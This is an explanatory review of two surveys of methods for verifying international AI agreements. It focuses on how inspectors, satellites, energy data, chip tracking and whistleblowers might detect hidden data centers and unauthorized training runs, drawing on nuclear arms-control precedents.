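# Surveys of verification methods for international AI agreements, and what they conclude about hidden data centers

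## What an AI agreement would forbid and how cheating could be noticed

Verification of an international AI agreement means any process by which one party finds out whether another is complying. No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may develop, but researchers have tried to work out how states could check compliance with one. Two surveys cover much of this work. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues reviewed ten methods for detecting violations. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), a report by 27 authors led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues started with the kinds of agreement states might want and asked which of them could be verified. Both groups had to consider that a state might train AI in a secret data center, a building full of networked computers.

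Wasil and colleagues give several reasons for limiting AI, including mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and misuse by malicious actors. They are most concerned about loss of control, in which a capable system pursues goals its developers never intended. They report that many experts expect safeguards against this to take years or decades to develop, and companies and countries racing each other may not wait that long.

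A state that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and removes only part of the danger, since the rivals carry on. Two states might each prefer that both slow down and still both race, because neither can see whether the other has slowed. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting. If each side can detect the other's defection, they may accept an agreement they would otherwise reject. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning signs that are reliable and appear before the cheater has gained any meaningful advantage. Their survey leaves enforcement, or how the other parties respond to a violation, to later work.

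In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also called for such tools. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One signer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, did call for a slowdown two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) put coordination with authoritarian governments last of three steps and warned that compliance would be difficult to verify. Washington and Beijing are not close to such coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed White House steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline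 would not impose any limits.

### Two kinds of violation

Most proposals try to limit training, the stage at which a model acquires its abilities, because training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computation. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. A FLOP threshold caps the total that anyone may use to train one model. According to Wasil and colleagues, the most powerful systems in 2024 had used about 10^25 FLOP. The speed of a chip or data center is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

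Developers do this work on specialized processors called AI chips, which the literature also calls compute. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. A training run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 116,000 chip-days, or about 1,160 chips running for 100 days without idling. In practice chips do idle, so the run would need more of them. Buying that many chips would be a large expense for a private person but a very small one for a state.

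Wasil and colleagues divide violations into unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. A training run that exceeds the threshold or lacks a required license can take place in a data center that inspectors already know about, and nothing about the building would reveal the violation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a detailed design for checking training runs, notes that harmful and beneficial models need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

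Wasil and colleagues' survey counts a known site as an unauthorized data center if it has more computing capacity than the agreement allows, which an inspector could find by counting chips. Undeclared sites are a harder case. A declared site is one that a state has reported under the agreement. An undeclared site is one it has not reported, perhaps through carelessness, and a hidden data center is an undeclared site that the state deliberately conceals. Inspectors cannot use their instruments, however good, at a site they have not located. An honest state also cannot easily clear itself of suspicion, because opening every declared building to inspection does not prove that there are no others, a difficulty Harack and colleagues discuss at length.

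As checks inside declared sites improve, a determined cheater has more reason to build an undeclared site.

### The arms-control record

Both surveys draw heavily on nuclear and chemical arms control. The first US-Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, agreed in 1972, relied on national technical means, which are ways of watching another state without its permission, chiefly by satellite. Each side counted the other's missile silos and submarines, which worked because these were large and hard to move. The two sides limited launchers rather than the number of warheads inside each missile, because the warheads weren't visible to satellites.

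The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles, many of them mobile. To verify the ban, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their territory. Harack and colleagues use the treaty as their example of better verification making a new agreement possible. Under START I, signed in 1991, inspectors also monitored certain facilities continuously.

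New START, in force from 2011, had the most developed rules of the series. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side gave the other a database of its missiles, bombers and launchers and could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. In ten of these, inspectors could visit an active base, pick a missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. The other eight inspections were for sites that held only non-deployed missiles and launchers. Every missile carried a unique identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled long-range missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it.

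Inspectors under New START checked whether the declaration was true. Finding something a government had left out of it depended mainly on satellites and intelligence. The identifiers also helped, because a missile without a listed number would have been evidence of an omission.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not used for weapons, also works mostly from declarations. Its inspectors visit declared facilities and put numbered seals on nuclear material that reveal tampering. The agency also uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan visits. Iraq is the standard example of the limits of this approach. Inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites during the 1980s, but the world learned the extent of its secret enrichment program only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical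 Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared plants that make toxic chemicals and their ingredients. Its rules also let a member that suspects cheating demand a "challenge inspection" of a particular site at short notice. Wasil and colleagues suggest copying challenge inspections for data centers. These inspections can reach undeclared sites, but only if someone first suspects the right place.

Their description of New START needs correcting. In August 2024 they wrote that the treaty provides for 18 inspections a year, but no inspections had taken place for more than four years. The United States and Russia stopped them in 2020 because of COVID-19, and in February 2023 Russia suspended both inspections and data exchanges, as Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to observe its central limits for another year, but the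 United States did not reply.

The United States now relies mainly on satellites and similar means to assess Russian forces, and these give less confidence than inspections did, according to *After New START* (2026). On November 19, 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States agreed to open a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement included no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). New START remains good evidence that hostile governments can let each other count warheads, but it gives little reason to expect that access to survive a crisis between them.

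### Shavit's design for declared chips

Shavit's proposal is meant to give AI inspectors something to count. It has two roles, which Harack and colleagues also use. The Prover is the state or company that claims to comply, and the Verifier checks that claim. Shavit assumes that the Prover would like to cheat but will do so only if it can still appear innocent.

1. **The chips keep a trace.** At random moments the chip's built-in software, its firmware, briefly freezes the chip and copies the piece of the model then in its memory. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the copy is a snapshot of part of a model at one point in its training. The Prover stores the copy. The firmware also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that matches only that exact copy, and keeps it where the Prover cannot alter it. If the timing were predictable, the Prover could load fake weights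 just before each snapshot.

2. **The developer keeps a record.** For each run the Prover saves a training transcript: the data in order, the settings, and full copies of the model at intervals. It must be able to match every snapshot to a transcript. To test one without rerunning the whole of training, the Verifier repeats a few short segments and compares the results with the saved copies. This happens on an isolated set of computers that both sides trust, so the Prover's secrets stay there.

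3. **Inspectors sample the chips.** They pick chips at random, go to them or have them brought to a neutral place, and check the serial numbers. They then read the logged hashes and look for signs of physical tampering. Shavit insists on the physical visit because a state with unlimited access to its own chips can probably defeat their electronic defenses, but would struggle to do so without leaving damage.

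4. **Governments track the supply.** An international consortium monitors the factories that make advanced chips, follows each chip to its buyer and enters it in a directory of owners. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips of the required fineness, which is what makes the idea plausible.

If all four parts work, a Prover can't hide a forbidden run indefinitely. If it withholds the logs, inspectors will eventually pick one of the chips involved. Any transcript it provides will either fail the rerun because it is false or reveal the forbidden run because it is true.

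Shavit acknowledges that not all four parts work yet. Other researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the transcript test, and Shavit leaves a secure version as an open problem. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and there was no straightforward way to tell from the chip which job it was running. Until someone finds one, some chips must be exempt from logging, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the Prover lets the Verifier monitor.

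### How many chips to check

Sampling is attractive because inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip. Suppose that 1% of a state's listed chips hold evidence of a violation. A single random check misses with probability 0.99, so 300 checks all miss with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.05. Inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip with evidence. Three hundred checks work about as well for a million chips as for ten thousand, provided that 1% hold evidence in both cases.

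A cheater can influence the share. If it falls to 0.1%, the same 300 checks succeed only 26% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. Shavit's formula computes the share from the fraction of the fleet that the run must have occupied, which is smaller for a small run or a large fleet, and the chance that a participating chip saved a snapshot during the monitoring period. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day period, that chance is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%.

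Shavit calculated how many chip checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a prohibited run within a month of its end. Thehypothetical run uses roughly 10^25 FLOP over a year, which occupies at least 314 H100s. A Prover with 100,000 chips would face 771 checks a year, and one with ten million would face about 77,000. A government could also spread a run over many companies so that each contributes only a small share of its chips. Shavit proposes treating the world's chips as a single fleet to address this. A fleet of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

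Shavit promises detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit doesn't show a violation. A Verifier can correct for this by setting the working limit at half the real one.

A much larger gap is that inspectors sample only chips listed in the directory. If a state trains its forbidden model entirely on chips that were never listed, the share of listed chips involved is zero, and so is the chance of finding one in 300 checks (1 − 1^300). More checks would not help. Sampling can still catch an owner who has secretly sold or moved a listed chip, because the owner cannot produce it when an inspector asks for its serial number.

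The directory would have to be very nearly complete. In a world with ten million chips, a list that is 99.99% complete leaves out 1,000, and 1,000 H100s running without pause perform 10^25 FLOP in 116 days. The directory could be less complete if the threshold were higher. Performing 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take 100,000 missing chips, 1% of the world's stock, and a gap that large should be harder to overlook. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation in 2023, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible for governments to locate, so the system could not reliably detect runs below a certain size. Those older chips may matter less over time as newer ones appear. For chips missing from the directory, Shavit's second layer of assurance is to inspect the data centers that house them, "if those datacenters are detectable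 via other signals".

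## The 2024 survey by Wasil and colleagues: ten methods and their weaknesses

Wasil and colleagues published their survey as a workshop paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They read the literature on AI governance and on verification in other fields, such as nuclear security and biosecurity, and informally interviewed experts in technical AI governance. They included only methods that could directly detect a violation by a party trying to hide it. They described each method and gave precedents and an example of how a cheater might evade it. They say the process was not systematic and the result is only a first step. They also asked readers which methods were missing when they announced the paper on an online forum.

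The main text lists ten methods, but a chart at the end lists twelve. The difference arises because the appendix gives national intelligence services their own entry and splits chip-based reporting into two methods. The appendix proposes spying as a way to find hidden data centers that satellites miss, but the main text never assesses spying as a method.

Wasil and colleagues sort the methods by whose agreement each one needs. National technical means need no one's agreement, access-dependent methods need the consent of the suspected state, and hardware-dependent methods need chip manufacturers and their governments to accept common rules.

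### Watching without permission

Remote sensing means observing from a distance, mostly by satellite. Commercial satellites can make out details less than a meter across, which Wasil and colleagues think is enough to identify specialized cooling units or computing equipment being moved. They consider infrared images more promising. Chips turn electricity into heat, which might reveal a large facility even if the building is hidden from view. Image-classification software, which nuclear analysts already use, could help search the images.

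Besides the IAEA's use of satellite images, Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group that used commercial images to reveal new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. In both cases the analysts already knew where to look, so these precedents are weak evidence that satellites could find one unreported building somewhere in a large country. A state can also put a data center underground or camouflage it. They describe a data center's heat as difficult to mask, but also list concealed cooling as an evasion technique.

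Wasil and colleagues also count whistleblowers as national technical means. The term usually refers to satellites, intercepted signals and other remote sensing, as it does in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Whistleblowers fit Wasil and colleagues' wider definition because a government does not have to approve them. An employee, contractor or neighbor who notices something odd can tell another country about it. Governments could encourage such people with money, legal support and secure anonymous channels.

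Wasil and colleagues cite the whistleblower program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a precedent. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million after revealing that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. But they were reporting to a regulator with legal power over the bank, whereas an engineer on a secret government project would be reporting to a foreign state, which could offer a reward but do little to protect relatives at home.

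Wasil and colleagues recognize that fear of retaliation may keep people silent, that many potential informants know only part of the story, and that some reports will be false or biased. A determined government might also cut its employees off from outside contact. They suggest regular meetings in person, such as interviews that combine prepared questions with free discussion, but these would normally need the government's cooperation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND Corporation report that the survey had announced as forthcoming, notes that whistleblowers can come forward without a formal program but that regular contact is then harder to arrange. Classifying whistleblowers as a national technical means therefore fits informants who come forward on their own, but not the proposed interviews. The staff of a hidden data center would not be on an interviewer's list,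 although their former colleagues might be.

Customs data could show a country importing far more AI chips than its declared data centers need. The US government already makes similar checks on arms exports through its Blue Lantern program, before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Customs records reveal much less about a country that makes its own chips, and even a suspicious surge in imports may have an innocent explanation. Banks could also provide financial intelligence by flagging unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as American banks already report suspicious transactions. One such report led to several arrests in an international bribery case and the seizure of more than $100 million. But many buyers have lawful uses for the same equipment, and banking secrecy and intermediary companies can hide buyers' identities.

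### Energy monitoring, with a worked example

An analyst who knows how much electricity a site uses can roughly estimate how many chips are running there, and from that how many FLOP they perform. The data might come from espionage or from devices that measure activity on the grid. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. Those economists were testing a national total, however, and a hidden data center would account for only a tiny part of a country's consumption. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse measurements to reveal only large violations, and in their appendix they describe the method as plausible in theory but unproven in practice.

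The survey doesn't specify how large a violation would have to be. As an illustration, a site with 10,000 H100-class chips would draw 14 MW if each chip drew 1.4 kW, including its share of the cooling. Published figures suggest that 1.4 kW is slightly low. According to the research institute Epoch AI, a large data center that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of 700,000 H100s on 1.1 GW, or about 1.6 kW per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the example site would draw 16 MW.

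Assume also that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, about 40% of its peak, because chips spend time waiting for data. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds. The site therefore performs

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is three and a half times the 10^25 that Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024. The largest runs have since grown much larger. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

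A state may not need a record-sized run to train a very capable model, however. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The same assumptions as in the example give the size of site that each run would need if it had to finish in 100 days:

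| Training run | FLOP | H100-class chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model in 2024 | 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| Example site | 3.5 × 10^25 | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 MW |

The example site could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. It would use as much electricity as 14,000 American homes, by the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* that a gigawatt supplies roughly a million. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. That is possible, since the disclosure covers "most" models, but it doesn't help a Verifier much if the smaller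 ones are also near the frontier. Anthropic itself has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large AI developers start at 10^25 FLOP, which the example site would cross in 29 days.

Energy figures are also a poor guide to what happens inside a known site. Lee (December 2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one building could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month. A forbidden run of that size could go unnoticed among the building's ordinary work. Newer chips also do more computing per unit of electricity, so an analyst who assumed old chips would underestimate the FLOP.

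Wasil and colleagues conclude that national technical means are a valuable starting point because states have long experience with them and can use them without waiting for an agreement. They expect these methods to have trouble detecting software-level violations, data centers disguised as other heavy users of power, and computing spread over many smaller sites.

### Inspections

An inspector inside a data center can check much more. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, adding up the site's computing capacity, looking for signs of tampering, and examining the records of large training runs. Without activity logs like those in Shavit's proposal, inspectors would probably not detect an unauthorized training run, so even this method relies partly on new hardware.

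New START and the IAEA are strong precedents for inspecting declared sites. But the host has to agree to an inspection and may hide evidence before the inspectors arrive. Inspections also take a lot of expert time and may expose commercial or military secrets. Wasil and colleagues think limited access could ease this last problem by letting inspectors see enough to rule out a forbidden training run but not enough to learn exactly what the computers were working on. They don't explain how this would work in practice, except to mention privacy-preserving technologies that are still in development.

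Inspectors could also visit the factories that make chips. The most advanced factories depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits and come from one company, ASML of the Netherlands. The number of machines and the floor space limit how many chips a factory can produce. Inspectors could also sample half-finished chips to check for any required monitoring features. These visits would help a Verifier estimate how many chips might be missing from the declared data centers, although a state could conceal manufacturing capacity too.

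One precedent in the factory discussion seems better suited to hidden data centers. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would let a member request a search of up to 1,000 square kilometers for evidence of a nuclear explosion. A similar rule in an AI agreement would let inspectors start from a suspicious region, without first identifying a particular building as a challenge inspection requires. Wasil and colleagues don't make this connection. States would probably find such a broad search harder to accept.

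Inspectors could interview an AI developer's staff, review its software and check whether it had carried out promised safety tests. The IAEA is again the closest precedent, but its inspectors deal mainly with physical material, whereas a developer can change or hide software quickly. Development might also move to an organization that has never registered as an AI developer.

Wasil and colleagues judge that inspections provide stronger assurance than national technical means, provided the suspected state allows enough access. That is a demanding condition, even at a declared site.

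### Features built into chips

Chip location tracking would require every chip above a certain performance to carry a unique identifier and a secure way to report its location. If it worked, it would help reveal hidden data centers, since a cluster of chips would report a location where no site had been declared. Wasil and colleagues compare it with the IAEA's tracking of nuclear material and with an American law that requires electronic tracing of prescription drugs through the supply chain. Those systems rely on records kept by people and companies, whereas chip tracking would rely on reports from chips held by a government that might want to falsify them.

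Sophisticated owners may find ways to disable the tracking or make a chip report a false location. If a registered chip stopped reporting, inspectors would have a reason to ask to see it, though this alone would prove little because chips also break. A false report that placed the chip where it was supposed to be would be more damaging, because inspectors would have no reason to ask.

With chip-based reporting, a chip or the networking equipment next to it would send a signal if the chip's owner connected too many chips together or performed a prohibited operation. Wasil and colleagues would put the mechanism in the firmware and in the drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls a device. Chip makers usually write both, and users find them harder to replace than ordinary software. The closest precedent Wasil and colleagues give is a line of Nvidia graphics cards whose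 firmware and drivers could detect when the cards were used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

Mining is a narrow, repetitive task, and those cards did not have to notify a foreign inspector. AI training is harder to tell from other legitimate work, as Shavit had noted. According to the appendix, a detector tuned to miss fewer violations will therefore raise more false alarms. An owner might also modify the firmware, or divide the training so that no group of chips crosses the limit. Shavit's warning about states with unlimited access to their own chips applies to both methods.

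Neither method covers the advanced chips that companies have already sold. Wasil and colleagues suggest retrofitting this "legacy hardware" or phasing it out. Retrofitting would require access to the chips, so it could not be used on chips that a state had already hidden. A phase-out would leave those hidden chips usable for years.

The survey grades its methods by whether they need little, some or significant further research. Engineers still have to develop hardware for chip location tracking, and hardware, firmware and drivers for chip-based reporting. Wasil and colleagues therefore treat both methods as a promising long-term goal, even though they think these might eventually offer something close to a guarantee. Satellite observation and whistleblowing could start much sooner.

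### Combining imperfect methods

Since no single method is reliable, Wasil and colleagues propose using several at once, on the "Swiss cheese" model. Every slice of cheese has holes, but a stack of slices may have no hole that goes all the way through. Their appendix pairs each method with others that could make up for its weaknesses, including these:

| Method | Suggested complements |
|---|---|
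| Satellite imagery | Intelligence services, energy monitoring, chip location tracking |
| Whistleblowers | Intelligence services, on-site inspections, financial intelligence |
| Intelligence services | Satellite imagery, financial intelligence |
| Energy monitoring | Customs data |
| Customs data | Chip factory inspections, chip location tracking |
| Financial intelligence | Customs data, whistleblowers |
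| Data center inspections | Chip location tracking, whistleblowers |
| Chip factory inspections | Chip location tracking |
| AI developer inspections | Whistleblowers, financial intelligence |
| Chip location tracking | Chip factory inspections, satellite imagery |

Chip location tracking appears as a complement four times, more than any other method. It is also one of the least developed methods, and it would not apply to older chips. Without it, chip factory inspections have no complement left, and satellite imagery depends on espionage and energy monitoring. Energy monitoring in turn relies on customs data, which are of little use against a country that makes its own chips.

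The pairings also serve different purposes. Energy monitoring might find a site that satellites missed, which gives the Verifier another chance of detection. An inspection that follows a whistleblower's report can only confirm the report, and it won't happen if the whistleblower never comes forward. Confirmation is valuable, but it doesn't detect sites that other methods missed, which is what combining methods in the Swiss cheese model is supposed to do.

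Wasil and colleagues give no probabilities, so the numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose five methods each catch 30% of violations and fail independently, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely. All five then miss about 17% of violations (0.7^5), so together they catch about 83%. This is the best case for the Swiss cheese argument, and it shows why even mediocre methods can be worth having.

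The methods are probably not independent, though, because one good disguise can mislead both a satellite analyst and somebody studying the electricity grid. Suppose that half of all violators are careless, and each method catches 55% of them, while the other half conceal their work well, and each method catches only 5% of them. Each method still catches 30% of violators on average, but the five together catch 98% of the careless ones and 23% of the careful ones, or about 60% overall. Careful violators are the main concern for an agreement on dangerous AI, and 23% is far below the five in six that independence would imply.

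Correlation between methods can occasionally help the Verifier. A state that builds underground needs more construction workers and equipment, which creates potential informants and purchases to trace. This is a reason to combine methods that depend on different things, such as satellites and human sources, before adding another kind of imagery.

False alarms accumulate as well. If each of the five methods flagged an innocent state 5% of the time, at least one of them would do so 23% of the time. Governments could wait until two methods flagged the same state, which would cut false alarms to about 2%, again assuming independence. But this would also reduce detection in the best case from 83% to 47%.

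Better numbers would have to come from tests. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team plans how to hide a data center or training run, a second team works out how to detect it, and the first team then tries to adapt. They did not run such an exercise.

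## The 2025 Oxford-led report: which agreements could be verified, and by what

Harack and colleagues reviewed the literature on cryptography, machine learning and arms control, and talked informally with people in those fields. Their report synthesizes what they found, and its estimates of time and difficulty are their own judgments. Each of the 27 authors contributed ideas or writing but does not necessarily agree with every claim.

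The report makes four pessimistic assumptions so that its proposals should still work if events turn out badly. It assumes that developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered data centers with almost no loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. It also assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail.

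Distributed training, the subject of the first assumption, makes large training runs harder to detect by satellite. If a large model had to be trained in one place, an enormous data center would be revealing, because a state would need a pressing reason to pay for so many chips at one site. Developers who can split the work can use smaller data centers instead. The largest run in the previous section's table, spread over 100 sites, would need only 2,900 chips and 4 MW at each. Harack and colleagues note that Google had already trained a Gemini model across more than one data center.

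### Which agreements could be verified

The report groups possible agreements into five categories and assesses whether one or two examples from each could be verified. It gives separate judgments for an agreement implemented immediately and for one implemented after five years of serious preparation.

| Example agreement | Verifiable today (2025)? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
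| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

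Agreements to pool resources rate highest for verifiability because states usually design a shared institution to show its members where their contributions go. Sharing chips or knowledge is limited politically because the sender has to tolerate some risk of misuse. Agreements on weapons rate poorly because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy counter it, and because the owner can load different software after the inspectors leave.

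A cap on training would fall under rules on data center computations, which go from "No" to "Yes". Harack and colleagues think a crash program might make a few key data centers verifiable in about a year, while a system covering more of the world's chips would take one to three years of intense work. The forecast "Yes" depends on governments agreeing to install verification equipment, admit each other's inspectors and jointly build a secure data center for running the checks. Harack and colleagues call the secure data center a major crux and say it may prove impossible.

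Even if governments met all of these conditions, they would be checking only the data centers that a state declares. The state would still have to prove that it has no others.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Proving that it lacks the capability is much harder, because the Verifier has to consider every place the capability might exist. The same is true of buildings, staff and computer systems. Harack and colleagues describe three ways to cope with this problem.

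Agreements usually start from declarations, which give the Verifier a limited number of specific claims to check. The Verifier also searches for omissions, using satellites, intelligence and other sources that do not depend on the declaring state's honesty. Because the supply of chips is finite, the Verifier can also count them. The more chips it can account for, the smaller any hidden project can be.

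Counting chips sets an upper limit on cheating but, as with Shavit's directory, a small gap can leave room for a large training run. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips and the Verifier can account for 98% of them. The other 200,000 may be broken, lost or doing innocent work, but a cautious Verifier must allow that one state may have hidden them all. At the 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip assumed in the previous section, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^27 in under five months. They would draw about 280 MW, which would be conspicuous at one site but would be only 4 MW per site if spread across 70 sites.

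Secret production would increase the number of chips that could be hidden, because the 98% covers only chips the Verifier knows about. If a state had made another 100,000 in an undeclared factory, the records would still show 98%, but up to 300,000 chips could be hidden. Harack and colleagues reply that money and engineers committed to known factories are not available for secret ones, so analysts could at least estimate how much secret production is plausible. The estimate should be tighter for the most advanced chips, since only ASML makes the machines needed to print them. For reasons of space, the report does not examine the chip supply chain in depth and refers readers to other work.

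Governments would also have to decide which chips to count. Starting with the newest AI chips would be easiest, but any type the agreement exempts would go uncounted. Including older AI chips would close one such gap. Including powerful gaming cards would add a very large number of devices that are much less useful for large training runs.

How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the purpose of the agreement. Harack and colleagues imagine a verification system that works perfectly but covers only 80% of a state's computing hardware, and they give no general answer on whether the unseen 20% is a concern. It might matter little for an agreement on commercial standards, but 20% of a major power's chips would be far too many for an agreement meant to prevent even one dangerous model.

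### Watching from outside

Evidence that a state is complying may also help its enemies, a problem that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because inspectors would have seen the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies. An ideal method would show whether a state was complying and reveal nothing else.

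Unilateral methods, such as satellites and spying, do not require negotiating access. Satellite images can show the rough size of a data center, and other sources may indicate what hardware it contains, but none of this reveals what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues therefore conclude that unilateral methods cannot verify rules about AI training by themselves. They give these methods a supporting role, mainly to test whether declarations are true and complete.

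Intelligence agencies may sometimes learn much more, but a state cannot count on this, because its rival's security practices change. What an agency learns may also be hard to use, because of what political scientists call the disclosure dilemma. If an engineer at a hidden data center tells a foreign agency about it, that agency's government may expose the engineer by publishing the details, but if it withholds them, other governments have only its word.

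A challenge inspection could avoid this dilemma, because inspectors could confirm the site's existence without the engineer's evidence. But Harack and colleagues warn that states could abuse such inspections to enter places for unrelated reasons. If the agreement guarded against abuse by requiring the accuser to justify its suspicion, the dilemma would return.

Electricity data may be more useful for finding hidden data centers than for monitoring known ones, because an unexplained load on the grid could come from an undeclared data center. States regard detailed grid maps as sensitive, so Harack and colleagues suggest a confidential comparison. The Prover would submit a description of its grid, the Verifier would submit its own estimates, and a computer that both trust would report whether the two match.

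The comparison could itself leak secrets. A Verifier might submit carefully chosen estimates and use the answers to work out where the real loads are. A Prover might learn which parts of its grid the Verifier had already mapped, and hide its data center elsewhere. The report leaves the design of a safe comparison as an open problem.

### Asking people and sending inspectors

Wasil and colleagues grouped whistleblowers with satellites as sources that need no government's consent. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic, and mostly consider programs that the suspected state has agreed to. In one such program, everyone in a designated group who is sure to know about possible violations would travel regularly to a neutral facility, where they could speak freely. A whistleblower and their family might receive permanent sanctuary in a third country. Alternatively, large groups could answer questions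 over several days on a computer system that would release only anonymous results.

These personnel methods could work when little is at stake, but in a high-stakes agreement the state can keep anyone who has seen a violation away from the interviewers and give secret work only to people it trusts. Monitoring key employees with AI would not solve the problem, because the Verifier would still need proof that no other employees mattered. The monitoring would also create an extremely valuable target for spies. Harack and colleagues conclude that an important agreement should not rely on personnel methods alone, although states could set them up fairly quickly alongside other checks.

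The report is more hopeful about inspectors. An inspector walking through a data center can check the layout, chips and cables without seeing what the chips are computing. The visit becomes much more sensitive if the building also contains advanced weapons, so the report advises states to keep AI hardware away from military secrets.

Inspectors could not keep rechecking every chip, since Nvidia alone shipped about 3.8 million data center processors in 2023. They could instead examine a data center thoroughly once, return after repairs or when the Verifier demands it, and take random samples of the kind Shavit proposed.

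### Building verification into hardware

New features inside AI chips would take years to introduce, because companies would have to design them and then produce enough new chips to replace the old ones. The states involved would also have to trust these features, which are hard to inspect. A leading chip contains tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the known ways of mapping its circuits destroy the chip. Even if inspectors destroyed a few dozen chips and found nothing wrong, they could not prove that the remaining chips were identical. Watching the manufacturing process might help, but companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC guard their methods closely.

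Of the proposed on-chip features, licensing would be the most effective against hidden data centers. A licensed chip would work at full speed only if its owner kept renewing a digital permit, so a chip hidden in a secret building would eventually slow down or stop. But older chips lack this feature, and reliable licensing systems do not yet exist for new ones. A missed renewal, like a lost location signal, would also be weak evidence of cheating. If the Verifier issued the permits, it could disable another state's computers, and few governments would willingly grant it that power.

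Off-chip devices sit elsewhere in the data center, for example in the network equipment. They don't need the performance of a leading AI chip, so engineers could make them with older, simpler technology that both sides can inspect. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and install them in as little as several months. AI chips work in pods of dozens to hundreds, and the chips within a pod may exchange data too quickly for such a device to record. The researchers would therefore place the devices between pods and at the edge of the data center.

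### Checking computations in a neutral data center

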